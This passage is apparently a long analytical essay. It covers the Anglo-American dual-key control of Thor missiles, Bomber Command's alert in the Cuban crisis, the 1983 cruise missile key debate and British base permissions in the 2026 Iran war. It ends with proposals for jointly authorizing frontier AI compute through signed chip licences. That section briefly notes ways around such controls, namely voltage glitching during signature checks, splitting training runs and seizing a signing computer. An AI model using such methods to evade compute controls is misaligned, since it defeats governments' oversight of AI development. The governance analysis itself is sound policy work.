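SAC raised its alert level days before Bomber Command did. American forces measure readiness in defence conditions, or DEFCONs, with lower numbers meaning higher readiness. SAC went from its normal DEFCON 4 to DEFCON 3 on 22 October, and to DEFCON 2, one step short of war, on the 24th. Bomber Command, which had its own four-level scale, stayed at the lowest level, Alert Condition 4, until the 27th. For three days, the American officer at each Thor site belonged to a command at DEFCON 2 while the RAF crew in the same trailer worked to peacetime rules.

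Ministers had given the RAF little guidance. Sir Thomas Pike, the Chief of the Air Staff, attended the Cabinet's Defence Committee meeting on 24 October, and Woolven notes that the minutes do not mention Cuba. Sir Michael Quinlan, then Pike's private secretary, remembered the political instruction as "Nothing overt, please".

Pike saw Macmillan at 11.00 on Saturday 27 October. Macmillan did not want Bomber Command alerted, but he wanted it ready to act if necessary. Pike then warned Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, the head of Bomber Command, to be on the alert and keep his key staff on their stations. At 13.00 Cross ordered Alert Condition 3, the precautionary alert, which kept key personnel at their posts. The higher Condition 2 would have required the command to prepare three-quarters of its available bombers within 24 hours. Cross also brought every available Thor to fifteen minutes' readiness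 that day. He told his commanders in November that 59 of the 60 missiles had been made ready "simply by use of the telephone".

### How large a change was it?

Historians give different figures for how many Thors were normally held at fifteen minutes' readiness, though the figures mostly measure different things. How far Cross raised readiness depends on which figure is right.

| Normal readiness | Date of the figure | What it measures | Missiles added to reach 59 |
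|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | October 1961 | The required minimum, 65 per cent of 60 | 20 |
| 45 to 50 | December 1961 | The average that squadrons kept ready | 9 to 14 |
| 54 | November 1962 | Cross's own figure for the normal force | 5 |

The lowest figure comes from Twigge and Scott, who place those 39 missiles about thirty minutes from launch in normal conditions, citing an Air Ministry paper of August 1961. They also report that the RAF revised the rule two months later, requiring at least 65 per cent of the force to stand at fifteen minutes from launch. Richards found the two higher figures in Air Ministry files, and they show that squadrons usually beat the minimum.

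Cross's figure of 54 missiles is the closest in date to the crisis, but he gave it in a letter asking for more bombers on alert to make up for the loss of Thor, so he had no reason to choose a low number. He probably overstated the number by five to fourteen.

The RAF had taken one of its 60 Thors out of the front line in 1961 for its missile school at Feltwell, so 59 was very likely the whole operational force. Crews had practised the same thing a month earlier, in an exercise on 20 September, and had 59 missiles available for launch five and a half hours after the alert.

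Together the 59 warheads had a yield of about 85 megatons. *Bomber Command and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a later reassessment by Scott, one of the two historians of Thor, gives an estimate of 42 Soviet intercontinental missiles at the time. But the change from normal readiness was small, because on an ordinary day the RAF already kept 45 or more American warheads 15 minutes from launch.

### Readying the missiles without asking

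Twigge and Scott conclude that Cross fully alerted the Thor force on his own, apparently without consulting the Americans. The 1958 agreement left him free to do so, and the American officers at the sites had no way to make the RAF stand its missiles down.

The Americans must have noticed the alert, though. Cross later said that he could not have alerted the missiles without the 7th Air Division knowing, and that he knew it was reporting to SAC. The Americans therefore learned of the Thor alert from an ally that had already decided on it, much as Macmillan had learned of the blockade.

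Washington may not have known that Britain was raising its readiness. Scott Sagan, an American political scientist who studied nuclear accidents, found no sign that senior officials there knew. On 25 October the Joint Chiefs of Staff did report some British alerts, and Kennedy heard about three Valiant bombers and four Canberras assigned to NATO. He also received reports on the Jupiters, but Twigge and Scott found none on the Thors, a much larger force with American warheads.

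The two commands also seem to have had trouble communicating. Cross said in 1993 that once the crisis began nobody at SAC answered the telephone, and he suspected that this was deliberate. But his senior staff officer, Air Vice-Marshal Stewart Menaul, wrote that Cross was in continuous contact with SAC. Cross was in a better position to know, but his memory was not perfect either. He also said that he could get no response from the Air Ministry, although Pike told the other Chiefs of Staff on 27 October that he had just spoken to Cross. If Cross was right about SAC, the heads of the two commands that had to send matching launch orders were out of touch during the week when those orders were most likely to be needed.

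The Americans changed one thing at the sites during the crisis. George Stalker, the former launch control officer, told Twigge and Scott that the authentication officers took their keys out of the safes and wore them round their necks, as the RAF officers did. This would have saved a little time in a launch, but it also meant that anyone trying to take the key by force no longer had to get into a safe.

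Some missiles may have gone beyond fifteen minutes' readiness, but this is less certain. Scott cites evidence that crews raised some of them and held them eight minutes from launch, while Richards found no official source for a higher state of readiness. Bomber crews' memories partly support Scott. Michael Robinson, who commanded a Victor squadron at RAF Wittering, recalled that all its available aircraft spent several hours of that Saturday afternoon at five minutes' readiness, with the crews in their cockpits and a thermonuclear weapon aboard each. Men from two other stations told Woolven similar stories. The RAF's plans called for the Thors to go to the eight-minute hold when the alert bombers went to five minutes, so if the aircrew are right, some missile crews may well have followed the plan.

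If they did, and if the British key started the countdown, as the Harrington Museum describes, then some RAF officers turned their keys on 27 October, when neither leader had decided to launch anything.

### Did Cross exceed his authority?

Sagan suspected that Cross had changed the alert state without orders from the Ministry of Defence. He cited Lord Zuckerman, then the ministry's chief scientific adviser, who recalled that nobody there had given such an order. Sagan tentatively concluded that senior civilians, including the prime minister, "were not fully cognizant" of events. He saw the episode as a conflict between a commander's interest in readiness and the politicians' interest in safety.

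Menaul's memoir seemed to support this. He wrote that Cross had raised the force's readiness at about two in the morning on Saturday, under cover of an exercise already running. He added that hardly anyone outside Bomber Command knew the full details. If so, Cross acted nine hours before Pike saw Macmillan.

The records do not support Menaul's account. Richards found that the exercise took place in September, and that Cross was at his headquarters' autumn ball on the Friday evening. Bomber Command's two groups logged the alert at 13.00 and 13.07 on Saturday, both after Pike's meeting. Zuckerman may well have been right that the Ministry of Defence sent no order, but this proves little, because the instruction came from Pike, the professional head of the RAF, who had just met the prime minister.

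Cross also had the power to do what he did. Twigge and Scott explain that the RAF had designed Alert Condition 3 so that the head of Bomber Command could declare it without asking politicians, and they find no evidence that he exceeded his authority. Ian Madelin, a former head of the RAF's historical branch, defended him, arguing that he took only the steps he could take routinely and in secret. Robinson recalled that Cross had badgered Whitehall for five days for permission to bring his command to five minutes' readiness, which suggests that he knew the limits of his authority.

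Still, the prime minister's wishes changed somewhat as they passed down the chain of command. Macmillan did not want Bomber Command alerted, but Pike told Cross to be on the alert, and Cross declared an alert. This continued below Cross. No. 1 Group noted that Condition 3 had come with no order to prepare extra aircraft, yet by midnight on Sunday one of its stations, RAF Coningsby, had prepared every aircraft it had.

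The records show that Cross acted within his authority, but not that ministers knew how he was using it. Scott agrees that Cross acted within his powers but writes that it remains unclear what Macmillan understood about alert states or knew of the command's later actions. Sagan may therefore have been right about what ministers knew.

Cross was careful about anything the public or the Russians might see. He wrote on 31 October that he had been ready to prepare three-quarters of his bombers but could not give the order, because he feared its effect on the negotiations if it became known. He did not hesitate over the missiles, because he could alert them "inconspicuously". A commander who could easily raise readiness in secret had less reason to ask a minister first.

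### Caccia's advice

Late on Friday 26 October, Kennedy telephoned Macmillan again. He promised to take no further action before they had talked, and to telephone before doing anything "of a drastic nature", according to the transcript in the JFK Library's *President Kennedy's telephone call with British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan*. These promises were the nearest thing Britain had to a political veto over an attack on Cuba.

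Sir Harold Caccia, the Foreign Office's senior official and a former ambassador in Washington, did not think the American promise to consult Britain was worth much. On Saturday morning he wrote in a brief for the foreign secretary, Lord Home, which Macmillan also saw, that the promise "does not mean that we shall be consulted". He expected Kennedy to have decided before he telephoned. If Macmillan then asked for time to call a summit, he would hardly change the outcome, Kennedy would conclude that Britain had wanted to "chicken out", and the alliance would be damaged. Caccia advised that any British initiative would have to come within the next 24 hours and should not cut across what the Americans were already attempting.

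There were reasons to doubt this. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, had promised to consult Britain, France and West Germany before any decision. Kennedy was also looking for a way out and would soon offer in secret to remove the Jupiters from Turkey, so he might have welcomed a request for more time. But Caccia could not have known about an offer Kennedy had not yet made, and the blockade was a recent example of how the Americans treated their allies when they were in a hurry. Macmillan had come to the same view, telling Pike that the consultation Kennedy had promised might be "information rather than consultation".

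Caccia's argument shows a weakness in any political veto that an ally can use only at the last minute. Macmillan would have had to object to a plan that Kennedy had already chosen, with American forces ready to move, and his objection would have angered Washington even if it failed. An RAF officer who withheld his key would also have angered Washington, but he would have stopped the missile from launching.

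Messages given by telephone could also be distorted. Kennedy told Macmillan by telephone on Friday that if work on the missile sites continued for another 48 hours, "we are going to be faced with some hard decisions". Less than a day later, this warning had become an ultimatum. On Saturday afternoon Pike was telling the other Chiefs of Staff that Kennedy would destroy the sites by bombing, invasion or both unless he received assurances within 48 hours. Twigge and Scott point out that Kennedy had made no such commitment. The Murphy–Dean procedure relied on the same kind of call.

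### The offer to immobilize the Thors

In the same Friday call, Macmillan asked whether it would help the Russians save face if Britain immobilized its Thors while a conference discussed Cuba. Kennedy said he would "put that into the machinery", but he did not want "too many dismantlings" and thought the Russians might ask for the missiles in Turkey and Italy to be dismantled too. Macmillan replied that Britain had sixty missiles, more than there were in Cuba.

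Macmillan confirmed the offer in writing. He would propose immobilizing the Thor missiles to U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, "if it would turn the scale", and the UN would supervise. He admitted that the offer would link bases in Europe with bases in Cuba, but thought it less awkward for Britain to go first than to put the burden on the Turks.

According to Twigge and Scott, the message that Macmillan drafted for Khrushchev the next day set out the plan. The Soviet Union would stop work on its sites, send no more ballistic missiles and make those already in Cuba inoperable. The United States would lift the blockade and leave Cuba alone. Britain would immobilize the Thors while the standstill lasted. British experts thought that crews could take the missiles off their launch ramps and put them under cover nearby, so that inspectors would only have to look at the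 ramps.

The experts saw no military disadvantage for the Soviet side, because its missiles normally needed four to eight hours to get ready. Britain would have given up much more, since its missiles were fifteen minutes from launch. But the government had announced in August that it was scrapping Thor, so it was offering to suspend a weapon it had already decided to give up. Cross brought the last of the Thors to fifteen minutes' readiness on the same day that Macmillan was working on his proposal to take them off their ramps. It is not known whether Macmillan realized this.

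Caccia opposed a conference but supported the Thor offer, presumably because Britain could make it before Kennedy had decided on an attack. Caccia suggested making the offer through Sir Patrick Dean, who had negotiated the 1958 procedures with Murphy and was now Britain's ambassador to the United Nations. Dean received instructions to tell U Thant that Britain would probably agree to an appeal to immobilize the missiles, if saying so would make all the difference. Ormsby-Gore reported that Kennedy was "not happy" about Macmillan's initiative. Dean saw U Thant at one o'clock that afternoon, Washington time, and did not mention the Thors.

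Overnight McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, told Macmillan's private secretary that the president thought the proposal "not yet right". Bundy saw the Thors as a "card" to play in some other way if the talks came close to breaking down. Macmillan accepted that it was a matter of timing, and some of his colleagues had begun to worry that the proposal looked like appeasement. He was having lunch with senior ministers on Sunday 28 October when they heard on the BBC that Khrushchev would withdraw his missiles.

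Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, later thought that Kennedy had been politely refusing. Bundy guessed that Kennedy wanted Britain to act only when he chose. Twigge and Scott found no sign that Kennedy took any interest in the idea, and his crisis committee did not discuss it on the Saturday, which favours McNamara's reading. The difference was small for Macmillan, because on either reading Kennedy decided whether Britain could act on the idea.

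Macmillan did not strictly need American permission to take the Thors off their ramps. Britain owned and manned the missiles, so he could have ordered the RAF to do it, and the Americans could not have used their keys to stop him. That would have been a British veto used in advance on the whole force. But he wanted something from Khrushchev in return, and he could not promise that the Americans would lift the blockade. It is also unclear how much the Russians would have conceded, since Khrushchev demanded the removal of the missiles in Turkey but never mentioned the Thors.

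### Who held which power

The crisis separates four powers that are easy to confuse when people say that two governments "control" a weapon together.

| Power | Who held it | Limit in October 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| To block a Thor launch | Both governments, through their keys | Nobody gave an order for either to block |
| To set the alert level | Bomber Command for the Thors, SAC for its own forces | Neither had to ask the other |
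| To bargain with the missiles | Britain as their owner, but in practice only with Kennedy's support | Kennedy put the offer off until the crisis was over |
| To influence the ally's other forces | Neither by right | Each had to rely on persuasion |

The keys settled only the first of these. The last mattered most to Britain while an American attack on Cuba seemed likely, and Macmillan had some influence of this kind. When Kennedy asked his advice on 24 October, Macmillan argued for diplomacy over force, but he could not insist. On 27 October the Chiefs of Staff agreed that Bomber Command should disperse its aircraft if the United States was clearly about to move against the Cuban mainland. An American decision on which Britain had no vote would therefore have put British nuclear forces close to a war footing.

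The Americans had little more control over Britain's bombers. They could withhold the American bombs that some of the bombers carried, but Scott writes that during the crisis 24 Valiants at RAF Marham stood loaded with American weapons, contrary to the custody rules.

Peter Thorneycroft, the minister of defence at the time, later called Britain a "bystander at the brink". Macmillan disagreed, and his refusal of the NATO alert supports his view. But he had little say in when the danger ended. Bomber Command cancelled its alert on 5 November, while SAC, whose officers held the American keys at the Thor sites, stayed at DEFCON 2 until 21 November (Norris 2012, *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle*).

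## How the arrangement ended and why cruise missiles did not get a second key

When Bomber Command cancelled its Cuban alert in November 1962, Thor had less than ten months left in service. The United States had said it would stop supporting the missiles, and Britain had decided they were not worth keeping. Neither government had to use its key to end the arrangement.

### Notice from the supplier

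The 1958 agreement set no date for the missiles to leave, so the practical deadline was the end of the five years for which the United States had promised to pay for maintenance. After that, Britain would have to pay for maintenance and supply the parts itself. On 1 May 1962 Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, told his British counterpart, Harold Watkinson, that American support would stop after 31 October 1964.

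Twigge and Scott write that the agreement was due to expire in November 1964. The agreement had no fixed end, so they probably mean the five-year support term. That would have run out at about that time if the two governments counted it from late 1959, when the force was coming into service.

McNamara had little reason to go on paying for Thor. The United States now had missiles that could reach the Soviet Union from American soil, and it did not expect Thor to add much to Western strength after 1965. It is less clear whether he meant to cut off spare parts or only to stop paying for them. If Britain could still have bought parts, it could have kept the force going at its own expense. The rockets had years of use left, as the American military showed by using 55 of the former RAF missiles in space launches between 1963 and 1980.

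Washington could eventually have disabled the whole force by withdrawing support, a kind of control its key did not give it. But McNamara gave thirty months' notice, and Britain could end the force much faster by standing down its own crews.

### Why Britain let Thor go

In September 1961 the Air Council, which ran the RAF, considered keeping Thor for longer. The government had cancelled Blue Streak, the British missile, in 1960 with the Air Ministry's agreement, and the council admitted that the arguments for keeping Thor were almost exactly the converse of those that had led to that cancellation. Critics had judged Blue Streak to be a first-strike weapon, meaning one that an enemy could destroy on the ground so easily that it was useful only to the side that fired first. Thor had the same weakness, because it stood above ground on airfields that were easy to find.

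Labour had been calling Thor a first-strike weapon for some time. Thor could be a convincing weapon of retaliation only if the RAF planned to fire it on warning, before Soviet bombs arrived. Twigge and Scott judge that such a policy would have caused a political outcry. It would also have left the two governments little chance to decide jointly, because a missile attack would have given their leaders no time to consult.

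In April 1962 Sir Thomas Pike, the Chief of the Air Staff, warned the Air Council that an attempt to extend Thor would almost certainly lead to a concerted effort to cut the rest of the deterrent. The RAF had always preferred its bombers, which it expected to carry Skybolt, an American air-launched missile, to ground-based missiles.

Peter Thorneycroft, who had replaced Watkinson as minister of defence, put the case for withdrawal to the Cabinet's Defence Committee in July. He argued that Thor required relatively large amounts of manpower and money and could never be a satisfactory second-strike weapon. He also wrote that it was "not part of our independent contribution to the deterrent". This was because the United States held one of the two keys. The American key reassured Congress but made the missile less valuable to the British government, which had to house, guard and man it.

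There was a military case for keeping Thor. The twenty Thor squadrons were roughly equivalent to seven and a half squadrons of V-bombers, and without them Britain would have only fourteen bombers on quick alert. Then in November 1962, three months after Britain had announced the end of Thor, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara decided to cancel Skybolt, the weapon that was supposed to fill the gap for the RAF.

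Macmillan obtained the submarine-launched Polaris missile from Kennedy in December. According to Burr, the two leaders' communiqué recognized that Britain could use its Polaris force independently when "supreme national interests" were at stake. Unlike with Thor, no American officer would hold a key, though Britain still depended on an American supplier.

### How far was it a joint choice?

The order of events suggests that Britain was already moving towards withdrawal when McNamara wrote to set a deadline. Pike gave his warning on 9 April, three weeks before the American notice. Watkinson replied to McNamara that Britain would phase Thor out, and on 31 May the Air Council decided to complete the phase-out by the end of 1963. The Defence Committee approved the withdrawal in July, and the government announced it on 1 August.

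Pike may have had some idea what the Americans would say, so the three weeks do not prove that Britain decided alone. The closing date is better evidence. The RAF disbanded its first Thor squadron, at Breighton in Yorkshire, on 8 January 1963 and the last ones on 23 August, fourteen months before American support would have ended. If ministers had wanted to keep the missiles, they would presumably have done so until that support ended.

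The two governments had promised to decide jointly on any launch, but they did not end the arrangement that way. McNamara announced what the United States would stop doing, and British ministers then decided what to do about their own missiles. They agreed because both had lost interest. Each government could veto a launch, but it could not stop the other from withdrawing. If only one of them had wanted to keep Thor, it would probably have failed, because the missiles needed both American warheads and British sites.

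### The request for Thor's procedures

Twenty years later the British government had to explain why a new American missile would not have a British key. In 1979 NATO had decided to station American nuclear-armed cruise missiles in Europe, partly in response to the Soviet SS-20 missile. The first British base was to be Greenham Common in Berkshire. In a crisis the missiles would disperse into the countryside on launch vehicles, which would make them harder to destroy.

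On 17 February 1983 David Owen, a former foreign secretary, asked whether the RAF men who travelled with the cruise missiles would have their own chain of command, and whether the launch procedures would be the same as Thor's. Michael Heseltine, the defence secretary, replied (Hansard, 1983) that Britain had owned and operated Thor under a dual-key arrangement, whereas the United States would own and operate the cruise missiles under the "joint control" that the two governments had agreed in the early 1950s. He added that a jointly manned force, led by British and American commanders, would accompany the missiles at all times.

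Heseltine described Thor accurately, but ownership does not fully explain why Thor had a British key and the cruise missiles did not. Each Thor key belonged to the government that owned the part the key controlled. A British key on an American cruise missile would have followed a different principle, that the country hosting a weapon may lock it. The Americans could have accepted that principle, since a launcher's owner can fit someone else's lock to it.

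He also promised more than he could deliver when he spoke of "joint control". When another MP asked for the text of the 1950s agreement, the government printed the 1952 communiqué, which refers to "joint decision" on the use of the bases and does not mention control. According to the minutes in the UK Cabinet's *Basing of United States Cruise Missiles* (1983), Lawrence Eagleburger of the State Department told a British delegation on 1 March that ministers' use of "joint control" was causing great concern in Washington.

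### The case for a key

Margaret Thatcher met four senior ministers on 8 March. According to the minutes, they thought they were winning the argument against people who wanted Britain to give up nuclear weapons. The question of who controlled the missiles was more difficult, because some of the government's own supporters wanted Britain to have a key. About 35 Conservative MPs had signed a motion for one before its sponsor, Alan Clark, agreed to withdraw it.

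Ministers could answer Labour's complaints about American aircraft and submarines in Britain by pointing out that Labour governments had accepted those arrangements themselves. The Thor precedent was harder to answer, because Thor was the only land-based missile system stationed in Britain before cruise missiles, and it had two keys.

The critics could also point out that a promise works only if the other side keeps it. Ministers told one another that it was "hardly conceivable" that any president would ignore the understanding. If he thought Britain might refuse, he had many other weapons under purely American control. He was also unlikely to choose the British-based missiles for a first nuclear strike.

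That was a sensible reason to trust a president, but it weakened the case against a key. If the United States could so easily do without the cruise missiles in Britain, a British key would have hindered it little in wartime. As with Thor, the key would also not have kept Britain out of a nuclear war that the United States fought with other weapons.

### The case against it

The ministers' main objection was that missiles with two keys would deter the Soviet Union less than missiles with one, because Soviet leaders could hope that either government would refuse to launch. Ministers worried that if the only American weapons able to hit Soviet territory were in the United States, a president might hold back for fear of retaliation against American cities. Missiles in Europe were supposed to make that hesitation less likely.

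Thor had faced this objection too, and the two governments had accepted it. By 1983 the British worry had changed. In 1957 and 1958 ministers had wanted to show voters that the Americans could not start a war from Norfolk. Thatcher's ministers were more afraid that the Americans would not fight for Europe, and they thought asking for a key would suggest that Britain wanted to restrain its ally.

The minutes do not record a price for a key. If Britain had followed Heseltine's reasoning and bought the missiles in order to lock them, it would have paid for both the missiles and the locks. But ministers were worried about the political consequences. The Americans might have become less helpful over Trident, the submarine missile that Britain was buying to replace Polaris. Italy was already pressing for some form of dual control and would have pressed harder. West Germany did not want to control,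 even indirectly, a weapon that could strike Soviet territory, and it had accepted missiles only if at least one other European country took them on similar terms. A British key might therefore have undone NATO's whole 1979 decision.

Some of this was speculation, and ministers who had already decided against a key had an incentive to list its dangers. But the German problem was real. Britain had negotiated over Thor mostly for itself in 1958, whereas a concession to Britain in 1983 would have changed the terms for several other governments.

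### What Britain asked for instead

The meeting discussed several ways to strengthen Britain's position without a key. The table's middle column is a judgement about how much power each would have given Britain.

| Proposal | What Britain could have done with it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A British key | Physically prevented a launch | Ministers rejected it |
| A separate British message to the base | Withheld a confirmation that the firing order needed | Ministers left it for further study |
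| More RAF guards | Obstructed the missiles on their way out of the base | Heseltine planned to add about 200 to the 220 already agreed |
| Joint decision before the missiles left base | Refused consent to dispersal | Britain accepted an exception for emergencies |
| A public promise by the president | Accused him openly if he broke it | Reagan made a looser statement in May |

The separate message was the most interesting of these. The prime minister's agreement would travel through British channels to the base commander, or to the senior British officer there, and an order to fire would not be valid until that agreement arrived. Thor had worked in much the same way, and the scheme would also have closed the gap in the American annex to Murphy–Dean. But a launcher with no British lock could still have fired before the agreement arrived, so the scheme would have protected Britain only if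 the Americans at the base followed the procedure.

Extra guards would have given Britain a cruder kind of physical control. They would have made up as much as two-thirds of the force defending the missiles, and ministers noted that in practice the missiles could not leave their bases without the RAF's active help. The guards could have obstructed a convoy, but they could have done much less about a missile already in the woods, because they held nothing that the launcher needed.

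The argument over dispersal went back to the difference between readying a weapon and using it, which had mattered so much in October 1962. The Americans were willing to redraft Murphy–Dean thoroughly, based on British proposals, once the British had assured them that this was separate from any request for a key. The one substantial change they resisted was Britain's proposal to require a joint decision before the missiles left their bases, as well as before anyone fired them. They replied that only political leaders could authorize the use of nuclear weapons, but that military commanders had to be free to move the missiles out of danger, as Murphy–Dean already allowed them to do with nuclear bombers.

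Thatcher told her officials to keep asking for the prime minister's agreement to dispersal, on the understanding that NATO's commander could act without it in an emergency, when dispersal was most likely to matter. The new text became the Wright–Eagleburger agreement, named after Eagleburger and the British ambassador, Sir Oliver Wright. According to Burr, it extended the joint decision to cover launching the cruise missiles and authorized NATO to disperse them in an emergency.

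Ministers also wanted something they could show the public, because the new agreement was secret. Thatcher thought it would be most convincing if the president said publicly that he would not contemplate releasing American nuclear weapons based in Britain without the prime minister's involvement. Burr quotes Ronald Reagan telling foreign television journalists on 26 May that he did not think either government would act independently of the other. Reagan added, "This constitutes a sort of veto power, doesn't it?"

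Britain's veto over cruise missiles was political, and Reagan's wording was rather loose even for a political commitment. He added that the United States would never act unilaterally with any of its allies, which made the promise broader and therefore less specific to Britain. Ministers had good reasons to put the alliance before a second key, but their critics were right that Britain had less control over cruise missiles than it had had over Thor.

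### American nuclear weapons and British consent now

The cruise missiles left Britain under the 1987 American–Soviet treaty that banned them. In June 2025 the British government announced that it would buy twelve F-35A aircraft, which can carry American nuclear bombs, and join NATO's nuclear mission. If the RAF flies those aircraft with American bombs, the arrangement will resemble Thor and Project E more than the cruise missiles. The United States will control the bombs, but Britain will own the aircraft and employ the pilots, so it will be able to stop a mission by grounding them.

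*All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's 2025 report for the Federation of American Scientists, explains that only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. This "sole authority" rests largely on policy and tradition. The National Security Council first adopted it in 1948, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in a 2024 report to Congress. A promise to consult London is therefore a limit that a president accepts but could disregard, and it gives no British official a place in the American chain of command.

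### Permission to use the bases in 2026

The 2026 war with Iran tested British consent to the use of bases by conventional bombers. In February the United States reportedly asked to launch an attack from the bases at Fairford in Gloucestershire and Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. Drone Wars UK's *The use of Fairford air base for US military strikes against Iran* (2026) cites a *Times* report of 19 February that Britain was blocking the request. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran*, also relying on the British press, attributes the refusal to the Attorney General's advice that Britain might become complicit in an unlawful act.

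Al Carns, a junior defence minister, confirmed in *RAF Fairford* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, that British bases had not been involved in the initial strikes. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, said in *PM statement on Iran* (2026) that Britain had deliberately stayed out. The refusal stopped American bombers attacking from British runways, but like a refusal under Murphy–Dean it did not bind American forces elsewhere, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February anyway.

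Starmer gave a narrower permission on 1 March, after Iran had begun firing at countries across the region. American forces could use British bases for a "specific and limited defensive purpose", which was to destroy Iranian missiles in depots or on launchers. Britain would not join the strikes. The legal basis was collective self-defence, a state's right to help others that have been attacked.

Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) shows how hard this limit would be to apply. The permission covered missile sites that Iran had used against countries not previously involved in the war. On a strict reading, a pilot flying from Fairford could bomb a site that threatened the Gulf states but not one that threatened only American troops or Israel. Iran could fire at any of them from the same site, and nobody could be sure which country would be next.

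American bombers began flying missions from Fairford on 10 March, and ten days later ministers extended the permission to cover strikes on sites that Iran was using to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer later in the year, approved a similar policy, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Burnham approves use of British bases for US operations in Iran*, which cites Bloomberg.

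It is doubtful whether Britain could check individual missions. An MP asked whether the government would assess each American use of the bases, and Carns replied in *Iran* (2026) that it considered permissions "on a case-by-case basis". He did not say whether a case meant a single flight or a whole campaign. Drone Wars UK reports that the Ministry of Defence declined to say whether it approved targets beforehand or checked them afterwards. The group argues that the bombers flew under a purely American chain of command, and that some crews may have received their targets only after take-off, as crews from Fairford did during the 2003 Iraq war.

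Drone Wars UK campaigns against the use of Fairford and had no inside knowledge of the arrangements, but its description of the chain of command is plausible, and the government published nothing that contradicted it. British officers in allied headquarters can sometimes hold a "red card", which lets them keep British aircraft out of an attack that breaks British rules. The group thinks they probably could not do the same with an American bomber. If that is right, Britain could decide whether the bombers came and what they were supposed to attack, but once they were in the air it had to rely on the Americans to tell it where they went.

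The United States did not need British permission to move its aircraft out of danger, as Murphy and Dean had agreed in 1958. On 4 October it flew twelve B-1 bombers home from Fairford because it feared an Iranian drone attack on the base, according to *The U.S. Military Struggles to Protect Its Bases Amid Failing Iran War* (Turse, 2026). The details of the plot come from unnamed American officials, but President Trump confirmed that there had been "some threats". A few days earlier, British police had arrested six men over a suspected attack on the base, and later released them on bail. Britain could not move the base, so it still faced the risk of an attack there.

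## How two governments could jointly authorize AI compute

British ministers could refuse American bombers the use of Fairford, but they probably had no way to stop one that had already taken off. A government that wanted firmer control over another country's AI work would need to hold something the computers cannot run without.

Frontier AI compute means the large clusters of specialized chips that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments can control these clusters more easily than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but a large training run often needs thousands of chips in one data centre, and only a few companies can make them.

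Governments can also measure how much computing a run uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) mentions two thresholds that might trigger closer scrutiny: 10²⁵ calculations for a single training run, and 10²⁰ calculations per second for a cluster. A cluster running at 10²⁰ calculations per second would reach 10²⁵ in about 28 hours.

### What the second key would be

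Each government's key would probably be a secret number, called a private key, which it would use to sign electronic messages. The chips would contain the matching public keys, which can be used to check that a signature is genuine but not to forge one.

In an early version of this idea, Sastry and colleagues suggested altering chips so that they would process a job only after every party had signed it. They described this as sharing control of a "start switch". The parties might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body. They called the proposal speculative and thought perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes the same kind of control among the features that a group of allied, chip-producing states could require, an arrangement closer to the British and American case.

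Sastry and colleagues compare their start switch to the permissive action link, a lock that Kennedy ordered for nuclear weapons in 1962. Only Americans held the code to those locks, so Thor's two keys are a better precedent for joint control. A chip that needed both governments' signatures would give each of them a physical veto, while a treaty that only promised consultation before a large training run would give them a political one, as the Murphy–Dean agreement did.

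The governments would also need to know what they were authorizing. A prime minister who agreed to launch Thor would have known what the missile did, but nobody knows for certain what a new model will be able to do before its developer trains it. Sastry and colleagues point out that the key holders would need details of the training run, and that the developer might want to keep some of them secret. They suggest more research on zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

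### A licence that runs out

The most direct design is a chip that works only while it has a current licence. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes one on paper. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, which together would take up less than one per cent of its area. Each block would work in the same way:

1. The block generates a new random number, and the chip's owner passes it to whoever authorizes the work.
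2. The authorizer signs the number and returns it as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. When none is left, the block shuts off the part of the chip that it controls.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie leaves open who the authorizer would be, but suggests it could be countries that have signed an international agreement. With two governments, the chip could require a signature from each, or each could hold a share of a single signing key that works only when they combine the shares.

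If one government refused to sign a new licence, the chips would keep running until the old one ran out. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection would not stop legitimate work. That could be too long for a very large cluster. At 10²⁰ calculations a second, a three-day licence would allow about 2.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, more than twice the limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention for a whole training run. The governments would therefore need to cap the number of calculations as well as the time. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes such a licence, with a computing budget and an expiry date that the chip could enforce without a network connection.

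In Petrie's design, the allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so after an ordinary power cut the data centre would have to wait for both governments to sign again.

No official could read all these licences. Petrie's figures assume a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day, or two billion licences a day. Computers would have to sign them automatically for as long as an official's approval stood. *Resourced Authority* therefore separates a slow decision, which people make, from fast enforcement on the chip, and places the real authority in the signing key. Each government's veto would then depend on how well it protected its signing computer. An intruder who took over one of these computers could approve work in that government's name, but the work would still need the other government's signature.

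The governments might not want to license every job. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chips could require a licence only for computations above a certain size. To enforce this, the chips in a cluster would have to exchange reliable records of their work and add them up. A developer might still stay under the limit by training several smaller models and joining them into one system. The paper suggests that developers could report basic facts about their runs, so a regulator could look for suspiciously similar ones.

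A weaker version might work on chips that already exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests adding licences through an update to the firmware, the basic software that controls a device. A regulator or the other party to an agreement would sign each licence, and someone could carry it into the data centre on a physical drive. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that an attacker with access to the chip could sometimes get past such a check by disturbing the voltage as the chip verifies a signature. The manufacturer would also have to help, because many chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

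### Rules that need two signatures to change

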